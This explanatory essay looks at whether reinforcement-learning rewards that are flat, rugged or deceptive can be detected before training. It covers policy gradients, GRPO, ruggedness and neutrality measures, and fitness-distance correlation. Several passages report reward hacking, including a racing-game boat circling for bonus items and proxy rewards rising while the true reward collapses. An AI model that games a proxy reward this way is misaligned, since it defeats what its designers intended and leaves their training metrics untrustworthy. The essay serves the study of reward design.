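# Testing a reward signal before training: can flat, rugged or deceptive rewards be detected in advance?

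## What makes a reward signal informative, and what can be tested before training?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. A reward function gives each attempt a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers first applied the method to games and simulated robots, and now use it widely to train language models. For a language model, the attempt is a written answer, and the score comes from an automatic check or from a second model trained to imitate human judgements. Training fails if the score is the same whatever the system does, changes erratically, or leads the system in the wrong direction, and the failure may come only after most of the budget has been used. Researchers have therefore proposed measurements to take before training. Some come from the study of evolution and others from the practice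 of training language models, and they have had mixed success at predicting whether training will work.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. It is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, together with its score, and the return is the total reward collected during that attempt. Some tasks give later rewards less weight. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard formula, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every step before it arrives. A language model usually receives a single score for its whole answer, so its return and its reward are the same number.

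The same policy earns different returns on different rollouts because its choices, and often the task itself, are partly random. Training therefore tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible rollouts, weighted by their probability. A small change in the policy's parameters shifts these probabilities and therefore the average, so the expected return is a function of the parameters.

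Policy gradient methods climb by computing which small change of the parameters would raise the expected return fastest. The simplest case has a handful of options and one adjustable number, called a logit, for each of them; a higher logit means a higher probability. For this case Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update as:

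change in the logit of option *a* = step size × π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − average reward)

Here π(*a*) is the option's current probability, *r*(*a*) is its reward, and the average is the expected reward of the current policy. The term in brackets is called the advantage. Options that score above the current average gain and those below it lose, in proportion to how likely each option already is, so an excellent option that the policy almost never chooses hardly changes.

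An example from the same paper shows how much that last property matters. Three options carry rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One initial policy gives them probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%; another gives them 1%, 5% and 94%. The two policies are close together and earn nearly the same average reward, about 0.15. But according to the formula, the first policy raises the logit of the best option more than five times as fast as that of the runner-up, while the second raises the runner-up's more than four times as fast as the best option's. Mei and colleagues found that, with the same rewards, training converged quickly from the first policy and behaved quite differently from the second.

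A language model has too many possible answers for this update to be computed exactly, so training estimates it from samples. Likely answers appear more often in the samples, which weights the estimate by probability. The algorithm also needs an estimate of the average reward to compare each answer against. Older methods trained an additional network to provide it, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as making the model more like the answers that scored well and less like the others.

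Suppose a group contains sixteen answers to a mathematics problem, four of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are wrong, or all sixteen are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update despite having used as much computing as any other. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens especially with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the current model.

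### Four ways for a reward to go wrong

Expected return can be pictured as the height of a terrain where each point is a policy and similar policies lie near each other. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced such landscapes in 1932 to think about evolution, and optimisation researchers later adopted them. Training is like walking through thick fog, feeling only the slope underfoot. The picture can mislead, because a real policy may have billions of parameters while the terrain has two dimensions, and because someone has to choose what counts as "near". But it does separate four faults that need different tests.

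On a flat reward landscape, small changes to the policy barely change the expected reward, even if much better policies exist. In another of their examples, Mei and colleagues take one option worth 5 and two worth 4, with a policy that chooses the best option only 0.2% of the time. The policy earns almost a full point less than it could, yet the gradient has a length of only about 0.0024. The gradient is this small because the policy so rarely tries the best option, even though that option's reward is clearly higher.

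In a rugged reward landscape, a small step in one direction can raise the reward sharply and a small step in another can lower it sharply, so the slope at one point reveals little about the reward nearby. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) documents this for policies trained by imitation to control simulated bodies. Good and bad policies lay very close together, although the imitation objective used for training was nearly linear over the same region. Each score was an average over the same twenty starting conditions, so chance differences in starting conditions cannot explain the jumps. Sampling noise can, however, make a landscape look more rugged than it is. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) mapped the reward of a simulated humanoid and found that the landscape looked very noisy when estimated from few samples and well-behaved when estimated from many. Anyone who measures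 ruggedness has to rule out sampling noise first.

In a deceptive landscape, the walker starts on the side of a low hill with the mountain across a valley, so each upward step improves the reward but leads further from the summit. "Deceptive" here describes the shape of a reward, not an AI system that deceives people. The unlucky start in the three-option example is somewhat similar, since training first moves towards the runner-up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified class of policies that outputs of mediocre reward can attract probability in this way and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. This is compatible with the theorem of Mei and colleagues that exact policy gradient on a table of options always reaches the best one eventually. Their bound on the remaining shortfall after *t* steps is 1/(*c*²*t*), where *c* is the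 lowest probability that the best option has at any point during training. If *c* is one in a thousand, the bound is a million divided by *t*, and reaching the best option can take far more steps than any budget allows.

The remaining fault is a reward that is easy to learn from but favours the wrong behaviour. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The reward was plentiful and the system learned from it. Better optimisation makes the result worse in such cases, whereas it can rescue a run from a deceptive reward, where the highest-scoring behaviour is still the one the designer wants.

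### Informative and correct are different properties

The boat example shows why we need to distinguish two kinds of reward. The intended reward is the score that would express exactly what the designer wants, and papers often call it the ground truth or true reward. It is rarely available, so training uses a proxy reward in its place. A reward model fitted to human preferences is clearly a proxy, and so are most of the "verifiable" rewards that a rule or a test computes. Shang and colleagues note that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code never cover everything.

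Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the intended reward, or that lower it, but researchers define it differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking when optimising the proxy gives it a lower true reward than the base policy used for comparison. Skalse and colleagues instead define a property of the two rewards, which they call hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never reverses the true order of two policies.

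The usual measure of a proxy's correctness is ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the intended reward. If the true order of three answers is A, B, C and the proxy orders them A, C, B, it gets two of the three pairs right, an accuracy of 67%. The measure is popular in large part because people can supply the true order by saying which answer they prefer, so nobody needs to write down the intended reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, whereas training applies the proxy to whatever the current policy writes, so benchmark accuracy may be a misleading guide to accuracy during training.

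Even when measured on the right set of answers, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and ignores how far apart they are. A proxy can rank every pair correctly and still give almost equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The reward variance (the spread of scores over the policy's own outputs) is then low, and the landscape is flat. Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore raise the intended reward arbitrarily slowly compared with training with a much less accurate one.

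The extreme case is a reward that gives every behaviour the same score. No system could learn anything from it, yet it is unhackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, whatever the true reward, because the proxy can never rise while the true reward falls. They also showed that, when all policies that choose partly at random are allowed, a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward is always hackable with respect to any true reward that is not constant. Complete safety from such reversals is therefore a different property from usefulness for training, and much of the confusion about "good" reward functions comes from treating a test of one as evidence about the other.

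### Why look in advance, and at what

Long training runs are expensive. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. The company used rule-based rewards for this run because it had seen reward hacking with learned reward models in large-scale training, and because retraining such models takes a lot of computing.

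Watching a training run and stopping it when something looks wrong is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Someone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the collapse. By the time the fault is noticed, the faulty reward has also shaped the policy, and the update rule makes such changes slow to reverse. Shang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which a policy that already gives high probability to a suboptimal output takes a long time to move away from it.

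How much one can learn about a reward before training depends on how much work one is willing to do. Inspecting the reward and the task takes the least work because it needs no rollouts. It includes reading the scoring code for loopholes and, for tasks small enough to write out in full, checking every pair of policies for reversals. The cleaning robot has eight possible policies and therefore 28 pairs, which can be checked by hand. The check is worth doing even for a task this small, because intuition is unreliable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is safe. The same proxy becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone. Such enumeration is impossible for a language model.

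Scoring random policies requires a simulator and some computing time, but no training. The tester draws many sets of parameters at random, runs each resulting policy, and examines the distribution of returns. If the returns are all the same, a learner that starts from random parameters has little to learn from. The method suits games and simulated robots. It is of little use for language models, because their reinforcement learning starts from a network already trained on a large body of text, which behaves nothing like a random one. Some measures from evolutionary computation also work on sampled candidates. One of these, fitness-distance correlation, relates a candidate's score to its distance from the best solution, so it can be used only when the best solution is already known.

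For language models, the natural counterpart is to score rollouts of the initial policy, the model before reinforcement learning begins. This still takes little compute compared with a full run. Sampling sixteen answers to each of a thousand prompts produces 16,000 answers, about 0.3% of the number that DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in training. The sample shows directly whether the reward would give the first updates any signal. However, it covers only the region around the initial policy, and a reward landscape that slopes toward better policies there may be flat or deceptive further away.

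A laboratory that has already trained several models on several rewards can use those runs, rather than theory, to assess a new reward. It can look for quantities, measured before each run, that correlated with success, and then measure the same quantities for the next run. Shang and colleagues tested their refinements of ranking accuracy this way, by correlating them with how well language models performed after training. The refined measures usually correlated better than plain accuracy, though the correlation could still be weak. Consulting old runs takes almost no compute, but producing enough of them to support a correlation takes more than any other method here. The result carries over only if the new run resembles the old ones in its model, reward and algorithm.

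Short trial training is a test "before training" only in a loose sense, since it runs the real algorithm on the real reward with a small share of the budget and uses the outcome to decide about the rest. A trial shows how the reward, initial policy and algorithm interact, which inspecting the reward alone cannot, but it can miss faults that appear late. In the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that more steps with such a signal may lead to reward hacking. A trial that ended before the hacking began would not have detected the problem.

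## How is ruggedness measured, and does it predict how hard a reward is to optimise?

Measures of ruggedness come from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection. These measures need a precise definition of a landscape. The standard definition, used in *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (Verel, Collard and Clergue, 2007), consists of a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates count as neighbours, and a function that gives each candidate a score. In evolutionary work, neighbours are usually candidates one mutation apart. In reinforcement learning, two policies might count as neighbours if their parameters differ by a small random amount, or if one training update leads from one to the other.

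These choices can change the measured ruggedness even when the task stays the same. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compared two ways of moving simulated bodies. One fixes the force at every joint for every time step in advance, and the other trains a neural policy that reacts to the body's state. The landscapes over sequences of forces had many separate peaks and became more irregular as movements grew longer. The peaks in the landscapes over policy parameters looked almost perfectly round. A ruggedness figure therefore depends on the representation and step size as well as the reward.

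### Weinberger's random walk

Edward Weinberger proposed the usual measurement in 1990. Start from a random candidate and record its score. Move to a random neighbour, whether or not it is better, and record that score too. After some hundreds or thousands of steps, calculate how well the score at one point predicts the score *k* steps later:

ρ(*k*) = (average of *f*(*t*) × *f*(*t*+*k*) − square of the average score) / variance of the scores

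Here *f*(*t*) is the score after *t* steps, and ρ(*k*) is the autocorrelation at distance *k*. A value near 1 means neighbours' scores differ little compared with the overall spread, while a value near 0 means their scores are no more alike than those of candidates picked at random.

Suppose a very short walk records the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, which give a ρ(1) of about 0.48. The same eight scores in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3 give about −0.73. Both walks have the same spread of scores, so the difference comes entirely from their order.

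The correlation length, −1/ln ρ(1), converts the correlation after one step, ρ(1), into a number of steps. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each step, it falls to about 37% after that many steps. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape.

Stuart Kauffman's NK model makes the numbers easier to interpret because its ruggedness is adjustable. A candidate is a row of *N* switches, each on or off. Each switch's contribution to the score depends on its own setting and those of *K* other switches. A random number generator supplies the contribution for each combination of these settings. Researchers still use the model as a testbed. For example, *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution* (2025) trained neural networks to search NK landscapes and varied *N* and *K* to produce different kinds of terrain.

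Flipping one switch replaces *K* + 1 contributions on average, its own and those of the switches that depend on it, and leaves the rest alone. Averaged over many randomly generated landscapes, the correlation between neighbours is therefore the share of contributions that survive a flip:

ρ(1) = 1 − (*K* + 1)/*N*

With ten switches and *K* = 0, ρ(1) is 0.9 and the correlation length is about 9.5 steps. With *K* = 4 they drop to 0.5 and about 1.4. With *K* = 9, every flip replaces all ten contributions, so ρ(1) is 0 and a candidate's score carries no information about its neighbours. (A walk on one particular landscape can give a somewhat different value. With *K* = 0 it gives 0.8, because it compares scores with that landscape's own average.)

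The model also shows why ruggedness should make search harder. When *K* = 0, each switch has a best setting regardless of the others, so there is a single peak and any climber that keeps improving will reach it. When *K* = 9, each candidate has one chance in eleven of beating all ten of its neighbours, so about 93 of the 1,024 possible candidates are local peaks. A climber will probably stop at one that is not the best.

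### Why flatness needs its own measure

Autocorrelation is undefined on a completely flat landscape because the variance is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A nearly flat landscape is more dangerous because the formula can give a value that makes the reward look easy to optimise. For example, a walk might pass through 1,000 policies on a task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, where ten consecutive policies succeed and all the others fail. The autocorrelation is about 0.9 and the correlation length about 9, close to the formula's values for the smoothest NK landscape above. But only two of the 999 steps change the score, so a learner that starts anywhere else has no difference in score between neighbouring policies to guide it.

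The neutrality rate detects this. It is the share of steps that leave the score unchanged or change it by less than a small threshold, and here it is 99.8%. Verel and colleagues call a connected set of equal-scoring neighbours a neutral network, which is a plateau in the terrain picture. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a study of programs that search for software tests, also notes that ruggedness alone may not describe a landscape of plateaus, and measures both ruggedness and neutrality. Scores split this way on real tasks too. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) found that most candidate programs for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in driving an underpowered car up a hill, scored badly, a few scored very well, and almost none fell in between.

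Vassilev's entropic measure of ruggedness combines irregularity and flatness. Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, set out the calculation. Mark each step of the walk as up, down or level, where level means a change no larger than a threshold ε. Then take each pair of consecutive steps and find the share *P* of pairs belonging to each of the six kinds in which the two marks differ, such as up then down, or level then up. The measure is:

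*H*(ε) = −Σ *P* log₆ *P*

The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher values indicate a more varied landscape. Repeating the calculation with several thresholds and keeping the highest value gives a single figure, *R*. A walk that alternates between up and down at every step scores only 0.39, because it contains just two of the six kinds of pair. A steady climb and a completely level walk both score 0, because the marks never change. The entropic measure can't distinguish these two cases, so it still has to be used with the neutrality rate.

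### Do the measures match what search achieves?

Rodrigues and colleagues tested both measures on evolving neural networks that classified images. The networks did not control anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewards for policies. They combined four image collections with three kinds of mutation, which altered the learning settings, the parameters of individual layers, or the structure of the network. For each of the twelve combinations, they ran ten walks and ten evolutionary searches and compared the two.

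At each of 30 steps, the walks moved to the best of three random neighbours, to stay in the regions that evolution would visit. An autocorrelation above 0.15, a threshold borrowed from a different landscape measure, counted as a prediction that the problem was easy. The predictions broadly matched the search results. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs of everyday objects, changing the learning settings worked well and gave high autocorrelation, while changing the network's structure mostly failed and gave values around or below the threshold at the longer distances.

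This is encouraging but weak evidence. In a series of 30 unrelated numbers, chance alone produces autocorrelations of about ±0.18, which is larger than the threshold, so a single walk cannot reliably classify a problem and even ten leave some doubt. Problems were judged easy by looking at their learning curves. The test also saved only a modest amount of computation, since a walk with these settings evaluates about 90 networks and an evolutionary search about 200.

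The overall averages make the entropic measure look better than it was. The table lists *R* and the search outcome for each combination.

| Image collection | Learning settings | Layer parameters | Network structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.29, easy | 0.45, easy | 0.43, harder |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 0.41, easy | 0.47, easy | 0.43, easy |
| CIFAR10 (objects) | 0.28, easy | 0.46, uncertain | 0.50, hard |
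| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.41, uncertain | 0.43, easy | 0.44, hard |

Changing the learning settings gave the smoothest landscape for every collection. That landscape was usually also the easiest to search, but not on the house numbers. No cut-off in *R* separates easy combinations from hard ones; one easy combination has an *R* of 0.47 and a hard one has 0.44.

*Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (Iman, Wei and Ahn, 2026) used much longer walks and found that the right prediction depends on the search method. The study encoded the problem of choosing fingers for piano pieces in five ways and took 50 walks through 5,000 points for each encoding. All five landscapes looked smooth, with ρ(1) above 0.90, and differed mainly in neutrality. When the methods worked on one piece at a time, higher neutrality went with worse results for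 a genetic algorithm, much better results for CMA-ES, which continually reshapes the region it samples from, and little change for differential evolution. Measurements of the landscape alone therefore can't show whether a plateau will help or hinder a search.

Neri and Turner (2023), in *A Fitness Landscape Analysis Approach for Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the original question. They measured ruggedness and neutrality for a neural network learning to control a simulated coupled inverted pendulum, in two configurations of the physical system. Learning worked best with settings that encouraged a lot of exploration when the landscape was very rugged, and less exploration when it was less rugged. This is plausible because exploration can carry a learner past a small local peak, but two configurations are too few to establish a rule for choosing the amount of exploration on a new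 task.

### A smoothness test at the starting point

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, developed a test that needs no walk and works on an untrained policy. They add random changes with standard deviation σ to the policy's parameters, score each changed policy, and calculate the variance of the scores. They repeat this with smaller and larger σ and plot the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of σ. Where the score has an ordinary gradient, it changes in proportion to the size of the step, so the variance grows with σ² and the plotted line has a slope of 2. A slope clearly below 2 means that small steps change the score more than any gradient could.

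The slope was 1.980 for a simple inverted pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the test implied that the change in score scales with distance to the power of about 0.43. Making a step a hundred times smaller therefore makes the change in score only about seven times smaller. The ratio of score change to distance keeps growing as the steps shrink, so there is no gradient for training to estimate. The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, also had a slope far below 2.

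The explanation comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical movements grows as e^(λ*t*), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards by γ^*t*. If the gap grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect, a tiny change of policy can have a large effect on the return. Wang and colleagues prove that when λ exceeds −ln γ, a policy change of size δ is only guaranteed to change the return by at most a constant times δ^*p*, where the power *p* is −ln γ/λ. If λ = 0.2, the landscape has an ordinary slope at γ = 0.8, but the power is about 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.05 at the common choice of 0.99. Their plots for the hopper follow this pattern, with a nearly straight line at 0.8 and a completely irregular one at 0.99.

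Some ruggedness therefore comes from how the designer sets up the task. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that the common practice of ending an attempt as soon as a simulated body falls also adds discontinuities, and that long tasks make the landscape worse. A designer who finds a rugged landscape can try a lower discount factor or a shorter task before giving up on the reward, although both also change which behaviour training favours.

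Training can still succeed after a failed smoothness test. Standard algorithms learn to control the hopper, for example. The plots for the pendulum and the acrobot magnify steps of about one ten-millionth, and a landscape that is jagged at that scale may still have a useful overall slope at the scale of a training update. The test also scored policies with their random choices switched off, whereas training averages over those choices, which can smooth the landscape.

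### Real ruggedness or sampling noise

Sampling noise halves the measured autocorrelation if it is independent from one score to the next and has the same variance as the real differences between policies. A true value of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and the correlation length drops from 9.5 steps to about 1.3. Averaging sixteen rollouts for each policy brings the autocorrelation back to about 0.85. Noise also lowers the measured neutrality rate, because two policies with the same expected return will rarely receive the same sampled score. A simple check is to score the same policy twice. If the scores agree poorly, differences between neighbouring policies are weak evidence of ruggedness.

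Because of this correction, the method needs a lot of computation when applied to language models. A walk through 1,000 slightly altered models, each writing 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, requires 1.6 million answers, about 30% of the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated during its training run.

Noise explains the jagged map of the simulated humanoid described earlier, which became smooth with more samples. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* estimated the true gradient from ten million recorded moments of simulation, then compared it with estimates from about 2,000, the usual number for one update. The two often correlated poorly, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative, yet the policies kept improving. Training can evidently make progress even when the reward landscape looks very rough in a small sample, so such roughness is a poor reason to abandon a reward.

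Even without noise, a single update can sharply change a policy's return. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) removed chance from the scoring: the policies made no random choices, the simulated physics was deterministic, and every attempt began from the same position. They took 600 policies from training runs of three popular algorithms, applied 1,000 different single updates to each, and scored the results. Many policies had neighbours with widely varying returns. For some, up to roughly one update in ten produced an unexpectedly bad result, which they defined as less than half the most common return.

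A failing policy collected reward at almost the same rate as a successful neighbour until it made one misstep, then fell or got stuck. Policies with similar average returns could also differ greatly in how often they failed after an update. One hopper policy with a fast, curved gait often failed after an update, while another that hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, stayed stable.

These results are compatible with the smoother map of the humanoid because the two studies measured different functions. Averaging over many random attempts can blur a cliff that is sharp when every attempt starts from the same place. The cliff may therefore have little effect on an algorithm that averages over many attempts, but it will matter to someone who deploys the final policy if a tiny change makes a robot fall over.

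Rahn and colleagues also studied the landscape at a larger scale by scoring policies along straight lines in parameter space between pairs of policies. The return often collapsed between policies from different runs, but almost never between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. A landscape can therefore be rugged at small scales and still contain long paths along which the return does not collapse. A walk with tiny steps would detect the ruggedness but miss these paths.

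Ruggedness also depends on the training algorithm. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) measured the spread of returns after single updates on four simulated bodies. With PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, the standard deviation for a two-legged walker was 799. A modified version that steers away from extreme outcomes reduced it to 196, with comparable returns. On another body, the HalfCheetah, the same modification increased the spread from 265 to 413. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far one can alter a trained policy before half of 64 altered copies stop solving the task. This distance was between 2.2 and 5.7 times as large for policies from evolution strategies, which learn from the scores of randomly altered copies, as for policies from PPO, depending on the cut-off. In both studies, the training method changed the neighbourhood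 where the policy ended up although the task stayed the same, so measurements on an untrained policy could not have produced these figures.

### What a ruggedness reading can predict

Ruggedness is most useful for comparing ways of searching the same problem. It can suggest which kind of change to make to a candidate, how large a step to take, and perhaps how much to explore. The smoothness test can also indicate that the gradient near the starting point may be meaningless. There is much weaker evidence that ruggedness can rank different rewards or tasks by difficulty. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that landscapes vary strongly between environments, which makes a universal threshold unlikely. Measurements may also go out of date during training. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues, 2023) mapped a different kind of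 landscape, in which the candidates are settings of the training algorithm such as its learning rate, and found that it changed strongly as training progressed.

Even a perfect measurement of ruggedness would not show whether climbing the reward leads to the intended behaviour, because it leaves out the direction of the slope. Multiplying every reward by −1 makes training seek the worst behaviour instead of the best, but a random walk still visits the same policies, and neighbouring scores still differ by the same amounts. The autocorrelation, correlation length, neutrality rate and smoothness test result therefore stay the same. The entropic measure is also unchanged, because swapping ups and downs does not affect its value.

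For the same reason, a reward with a smooth landscape can still be deceptive or open to reward hacking. The boat that circled to collect bonus items may have had a smooth slope to follow. Researchers in evolutionary computation built test problems called deceptive traps, in which a smooth slope leads away from an isolated best solution. Detecting that a slope leads away from the best solution requires some knowledge of where that solution lies.

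## Does correlation with distance to the goal reveal a deceptive reward?

Fitness-distance correlation measures how strongly score ("fitness" in evolutionary terms) correlates with distance to the nearest best solution across a sample of candidates. If scores rise as distance falls, following the score should lead to a best solution. If scores rise with distance, the reward is deceptive.

Forrest and Jones (1995) proposed the measure to predict the performance of genetic algorithms. These algorithms keep a population of candidates, copy the ones with higher scores, and vary the copies through mutation, which changes single elements at random, and crossover, which joins the first part of one candidate to the last part of another. Forrest and Jones reported that the correlation gave the expected results on problems of widely varying difficulty. It was also consistent with earlier results on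 two families of test functions where genetic algorithms had surprised researchers. They limited the claim to problems whose best solutions are already known.

### Calculating the correlation

The tester draws candidates at random, scores each one, measures its distance from the nearest best solution, and calculates:

*r* = covariance of score and distance / (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of distances)

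For strings of 0s and 1s, distance usually means Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Terry Jones chose cut-offs from his experiments, and Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues (2006), in *Deceptiveness and Neutrality*, list them:

- *r* of −0.15 or lower: easy, because the score rises towards the best solution.
- *r* between −0.15 and 0.15: difficult, because score and distance are unrelated.
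- *r* of 0.15 or higher: deceptive or "misleading", because the score rises away from the best solution.

The middle group is the least certain, and Jones advised looking at a scatter plot of score against distance before judging such a problem. The cut-offs also mean little until the sample contains several hundred candidates, because with only 100, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about ±0.2 between unrelated quantities.

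There are sixteen four-bit strings, few enough to check them all. Each string could stand for a policy that makes four yes-or-no choices, with 1111 as the best policy. The table shows three ways of scoring the strings.

| Distance from 1111 | Number of strings | Count of ones | Trap | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
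| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Correlation *r* | | −1 | +0.34 | −0.52 |

For four-bit strings, a reward that counts the ones rises steadily towards 1111. The trap function counts the zeros, except that 1111 scores 5. Distances to 1111 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the trap scores have a standard deviation of about 1.10, and the covariance is 0.375. The correlation *r* between score and distance is therefore 0.375/1.10, or about +0.34, which is above the cut-off for a deceptive problem. The trap becomes more severe as the strings get longer. With ten bits, a climber that always takes the best single change reaches the all-ones string from only 11 of the 1,024 strings, and *r* rises to +0.98.

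The needle function rewards only the string 1111. Its correlation of −0.52 falls in the easy range, although the other fifteen strings all score the same and so can't guide a search toward it. The correlation comes entirely from the one rewarded string. For *N* bits it equals −√(*N*/(2^*N* − 1)), which stays in the easy range up to eight bits and shrinks to −0.10 at ten. The cut-offs therefore misclassify small needle problems as easy but classify large ones correctly, provided that the tester has scored every string.

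### When the sample misses the best solution

Scoring every string is rarely possible, and a random sample of 1,000 twenty-bit strings has about one chance in a thousand of containing the best one. Leaving 1111 out of the four-bit trap raises *r* to +1, because the remaining scores equal the distance from 1111. This correctly indicates a deceptive reward, but calculating it requires already knowing that 1111 is best. Leaving 1111 out of the needle problem makes every score 0, so the formula divides by zero and the correlation is undefined.

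*A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) describes a software toolbox that measures distance from the best candidate in the sample, so it doesn't need a known optimum. This would be badly misleading on the four-bit trap if the sample left out 1111. The best remaining string is 0000, every score falls by 1 with each step away from it, and *r* changes from +1 to −1. The problem then looks perfectly easy because distance is measured from 0000 instead of the real goal, 1111.

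The toolbox's own example, a small problem of learning the logical function XOR, has a milder form of the same weakness. Among the points that gradient descent passed through, error correlated almost perfectly with distance from the best point, which the paper takes as evidence that training did not get stuck in a local minimum. (The correlation is positive because a low error is good.) But a run that settled steadily into a poor solution could also have moved closer to its own best point as its error fell. The correlation also depends heavily on where the sample comes from, since parameters drawn at random for the same problem gave a correlation of only 0.09.

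Random sampling has another drawback when good solutions are rare. In *Characterising Fitness Landscapes Through Evolvability*, Smith, Husbands and O'Shea describe a task where a neural network controls a robot. Fewer than one in a million randomly sampled solutions scored above half the maximum, although optimisation reached that level relatively easily. A correlation over such a sample describes only the poor solutions. Sampling closer to the optimum would help, but Smith and colleagues point out that collecting solutions at or near it amounts to solving the problem.

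### Counterexamples and replies

Even with a known optimum, the correlation can fail because it doesn't account for how the search moves. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a problem to show this. The best string is all 1s, and the score depends on the number of breaks, places where a 0 stands next to a 1. The string 00001111 has one break and 01010101 has seven. A string's score is 1 minus the ratio of its breaks to the average for all strings at the same Hamming distance from the optimum, with negative scores set to 0. This removes the relationship between score and Hamming distance, so the correlation is practically zero, and a scatter plot of 40,000 random strings shows no useful pattern. By this measure, the problem should be difficult.

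A genetic algorithm that used only crossover nevertheless solved it. With 24 bits, all 200 runs found the best string, after testing an average of about 56,000 strings, or 0.3% of the total. With 50 bits, 41% of the runs succeeded, and those runs tested about a billionth of the possible strings. Crossover suits this problem because it can join long stretches of 1s without creating many new breaks.

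Mutation alone never found the best string. It usually ended at a string that was half 0s and half 1s, which scores about 0.97 in the 64-bit version. Changing any single bit of the best string lowers the score from 1 to 0.49 or less, so mutation would have to pass through much lower-scoring strings to reach it. The two experiments had the same reward and fitness-distance correlation and differed only in search method.

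Jones had anticipated the difficulty and suggested basing distance on the operations the search performs. Altenberg tried this by starting from the best string and its opposite, applying crossover repeatedly, and using the number of rounds as the distance. Scores fell clearly over about the first hundred rounds, which correctly predicted that crossover would succeed. The equivalent distance for mutation revealed the valley. *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of GA Performance* (He and Mort, 1998) also proposes a version of the measure that accounts for crossover and mutation. These changes make the correlation more credible, but working backwards from the best string still requires knowing it.

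Altenberg also examined evolvability, the share of new candidates that score higher than their parents. It stayed high throughout the crossover runs, consistent with their success. But measuring it took as much computation as running the algorithm, because the algorithm had to find the high-scoring parents first.

Altenberg's counterexample concerns correlations near zero, and he left open whether a strongly positive correlation could also be wrong. Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith (1998) showed that it could in *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions*. They tested functions from a class that the measure rates as highly misleading, and both a genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber easily optimised every one.

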